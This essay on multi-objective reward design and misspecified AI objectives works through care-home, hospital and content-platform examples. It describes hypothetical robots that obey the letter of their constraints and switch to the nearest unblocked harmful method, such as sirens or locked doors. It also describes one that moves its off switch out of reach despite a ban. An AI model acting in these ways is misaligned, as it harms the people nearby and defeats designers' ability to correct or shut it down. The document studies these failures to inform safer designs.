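*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness must recognise dirty utensils, remember where things belong, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess in order to maximise its reward. One simple goal in a complex environment would produce many abilities. The reward is a single number, which according to the paper can represent attitudes to risk as well as weighted combinations of objectives.

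Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises and that a single reward is a special case, a vector with one entry. Silver and colleagues instead treat the single-reward problem as general and multi-objective learning as specialised. Both are partly right, because a multi-objective method can handle one objective unchanged, and a single-reward method can handle several once someone has combined them into one number for each outcome. But the single-reward method cannot then apply a non-linear rule to averages, as SER requires. According to the forum post, Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

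Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis is that abilities would emerge from pursuing one goal that a reward can represent. This could be true even if other goals were impossible to represent, so the theorems about what a single reward cannot express do not refute it. A footnote in their paper distinguishes this hypothesis from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can represent any goal.

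Vamplew and colleagues' argument about safety is stronger because it holds even if the hypothesis is true. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles that learns to use vehicles, persuade people and build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser. If almost any reward can produce such abilities, an agent's intelligence doesn't show that its reward was a good one.

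They also cite biology, where evolution selects for reproduction alone but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. One brain region may compare different goods on a common scale, but the weight given to each depends on the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is evidence against fixed weights, but weaker evidence against a single utility function, which could treat hunger as part of the state and value food accordingly.

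The forum post raises a technical objection to putting a non-linear rule inside a single reward. An objective may reach its threshold and later fall below it, so the designer cannot score the result until the task ends. The agent would receive no reward until then and learn slowly. Bowling and colleagues' construction avoids this by rewarding each change in utility as it occurs. Suppose the care robot's running totals are 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for compliance after one step, and 0.6 and 0.4 after two. Under the formula that selects a4, the utilities are 3.2 and 5.4. The designer can give rewards of 3.2 then 2.2, which add up to the final utility. The robot still has to track both totals, so Vamplew and colleagues reasonably ask why it should not use them directly.

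A reader of the post asked what several reward channels would let a designer do beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward. The reader agreed that an AI needs a lot of information about human values, but did not see why this technique was especially interesting. The reply gave three reasons: a single reward that covers every factor is hard to specify, a learner may be unable to find the best trade-off from it, and an agent learns nothing about rewards it does not receive. The reply also said that different channels could hold different ethical frameworks, including one written as a set of rules.

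The point about unseen rewards is the most persuasive, since multi-policy learning does depend on separate signals. The point about specification only partly answers the reader, because separate channels organise information about human values without supplying it. The post offers some practical evidence from its authors' work on side effects, where single-objective agents were sometimes much harder to tune for safety than multi-objective ones. Another commenter liked the multi-objective approach but wanted to move further away from reward maximisation.

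### Objectives that nobody listed

All these advantages depend on the designer having listed the right objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when she leaves some out. In its model, people's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another falls. The robot maximises a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes.

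Suppose a care home's robot divides its time between cleaning, x, and keeping the residents company, y. Both are measured from an adequate level of 0, and its limited time means that x + y cannot exceed 0. The residents' utility is

U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

so each further point of shortage doubles the harm. At first the robot does too little cleaning, and the designer tells it to maximise x.

| Cleaning | Company | Residents' utility |
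|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.06 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.02 |

The robot improves the situation until the two are in balance, then makes it worse without limit. Its objective would therefore have looked sound in an early test.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for this to happen. It concerns the set of states that the available resources allow and that people value at some utility level u or more. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, then fully optimising any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it names eventually brings people's utility down to u or below. This holds however low u is, provided an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if every such proxy has this effect, the sets must be closed and bounded. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction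 leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

The condition on the sets and how far an attribute can fall both matter. If the residents' utility were x + y, moving an hour from company to cleaning would not change their utility, and the theorem would not apply. If visits from relatives kept company from falling below −1, the robot would stop at (1, −1). Utility there is −2.5, up from −4.25 at the start, so an incomplete objective can still leave the residents better off.

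Splitting the robot's objective into several utilities does not help if none of them includes company. The theorem covers non-linear formulas as well as weighted sums, but not a task utility with a cap, because such a utility stops rising. If cleaning above 0 added no utility, the robot would have no reason to go beyond the second row of the table. But it would also have no reason to protect company if it had less time.

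The first remedy in the paper is to have the robot leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the listed attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the care home, this remedy prevents the harm but also any improvement, because all the robot's time is already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has named.

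The second remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. Each time, they compare the attributes' "sensitivity", which is how much utility a little more of each would add for the resources it uses. They then name the most sensitive ones in the objective. At the start, a little more cleaning is worth 16 times as much as a little more company, so they name cleaning. When a little more of either is worth the same, at (0, 0), they stop the robot. This works if people check often enough, know what matters most at each moment and can still change the objective. The robot must also be efficient, meaning it reduces company only as far as extra cleaning requires. Without that assumption, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guaranteed result.

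Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. The paper's example is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement would end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.1. If people instead name one low attribute and one high one, and the system keeps the other two fixed, the named pair moves to 5 and 5. Repeating this with the other pair gives a total of 20, the maximum.

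### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Listing every attribute people value may not be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that the earlier model considers only proxies with missing attributes. They study agents that value all the attributes people value but may trade them off differently than people do. They prove that if the possible states are bounded, some such agent will drive human value to η or below if and only if some point on the Pareto front is worth η or less to people.

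Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Buying cheap ingredients lets it serve more meals but makes the meals worse. The outcome with the most meals and no satisfaction is on the Pareto front, so some agent that values both will choose it. Similarly, a weight of 0.7 on compliance led the care robot to choose a1.

The paper also considers agents that value most states exactly as people do. Suppose two trains approach a junction where the agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the crash at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and misjudging one of them could be enough to cause a crash. In a continuous world, no limit on the size and frequency of an agent's disagreements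 with people rules out every catastrophic agent, because an agent may overvalue one terrible state and the states very close to it.

These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the objective they construct for the continuous case as not particularly natural. They recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. One is the quantilizer, which chooses from the best fraction of its actions instead of always taking the single best. This makes it less likely to pick the one action whose value it has misjudged.

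### Several designers for one constraint

The 2018 paper suggests having several designers independently write utilities for the same constraint, in case one is badly written. The agent then drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Vamplew and colleagues also mention independently specified rewards as a way to reduce the risk of mistakes.

Suppose an action should score −10 for safety, and five designers' utilities give it −9, −10, −10, −11 and +50, where the +50 is a typing error. Dropping the highest and lowest scores, +50 and −11, leaves an average of about −9.7, so the error has almost no effect.

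Now suppose four of the designers forget that the action exposes cleaners to a toxic gas. Their utilities give the action 0, and the fifth designer's gives it −10. The rule drops the −10, which is the only correct score, along with one of the zeros, and the average of the remaining scores is 0.

The method therefore depends on the designers making different mistakes. If each has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the gas, independently of the others, the chance that at least three overlook it is about 0.9 per cent. If they all rely on the same incomplete safety manual, the chance is 10 per cent. Designers are likely to omit the same thing when it is hard to measure, because they all face the same difficulty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the well-being of an online community is hard to measure in this way.

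The designers also need a common scale. Doubling a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, but it does change the average and may change which scores the agent drops. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would catch the toxic gas, but it would also let one overcautious designer block almost anything.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a designer forbids a harmful way of doing a task, the agent may switch to the most similar method that she has not forbidden. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose a hospital robot can make its deliveries in four ways:

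| Method | Task score |
|---|---|
| Push through people | 10 |
| Sound a siren so that people jump aside | 9 |
| Lock doors to keep corridors empty | 8 |
| Wait for people to pass | 5 |

The designer adds a constraint against collisions, and the robot starts using the siren. She adds another against noise, and it starts locking doors. It waits for people only after she has blocked every method that scores more than 5. A more capable robot could find methods she had never considered.

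Separate utilities make each new constraint easier to add, but designers can still leave out constraints that matter. Strict priority ensures that no task reward can outweigh a constraint as written, but a robot with an absolute ban on disabling its off switch might still move the switch out of reach.

Broader constraints should work better than a list of bans. A penalty for limiting what people can do would count against both the siren and the locked doors. Capping the task score at 5 would also remove the reason to prefer the harmful methods, though the robot would need another objective to make it choose waiting. Reviewing the robot's behaviour helps if someone notices each new method before it does serious damage, but a locked fire exit might go unnoticed until there was a fire.

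### Who sets the thresholds and rankings

Somebody still has to choose the trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that it should be the engineers, who are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for how others use the system. Suppose a patient wants autonomy of at least 0.7, her nurse at least 0.5 and her family at least 0.3. Under the threshold rule, the care robot would choose a3 if the patient set the requirement, a4 if the nurse did and a5 if the family did.

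Averaging the three gives 0.5, so the robot chooses a4. But if the patient claims to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.6 and the robot chooses a3, the option she really wanted. The median avoids this problem, because it stays at 0.5 whether she asks for 0.7 or 1.0.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking of several objectives. Suppose one person ranks safety above autonomy and autonomy above privacy. Another ranks autonomy first, then privacy, then safety, and a third ranks privacy first, then safety, then autonomy. Two of the three put safety above autonomy, two put autonomy above privacy, and two put privacy above safety. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they cannot supply a lexicographic order.

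Another approach gives each person a utility and combines these with a rule that favours the worst off. Vamplew and colleagues describe two such rules. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nash social welfare multiplies the n utilities together and takes the nth root. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 1, while another gives them 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, and two of the three people prefer it. But with Gini weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first scores 5.0 and the second 5.5. Under Nash social welfare, the first scores about 4.3 and the second about 5.6.

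The two rules respond differently when people report utilities on different scales. If the third person's utilities are a tenth as large (0.1 and 0.5), the Gini function switches to the first policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash social welfare still selects the second. Someone has to choose between the rules and set the Gini weights, and both are decisions about fairness.

The data developers use can settle such questions before anyone votes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* points out that alignment datasets often exclude examples that people disagree about, so models learn to imitate a consensus that does not exist. It also argues that organisations with the most computing power and data have disproportionate influence on the preferences models learn. The paper proposes putting hard limits for safety, legality and privacy ahead of other objectives, but the people affected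 may disagree about where those limits should be.

A developer can publish its priorities for others to criticise, but an ordered list such as "safety, honesty, helpfulness" could describe a strict ranking, a set of minimum standards or a weighted sum. Readers could tell these apart if the developer also stated whether a very small gain in safety would justify a complete loss of helpfulness. Under a strict ranking, it always would. Under a minimum standard, it would only while safety was below the standard, and under a weighted sum, it would depend on the weights.
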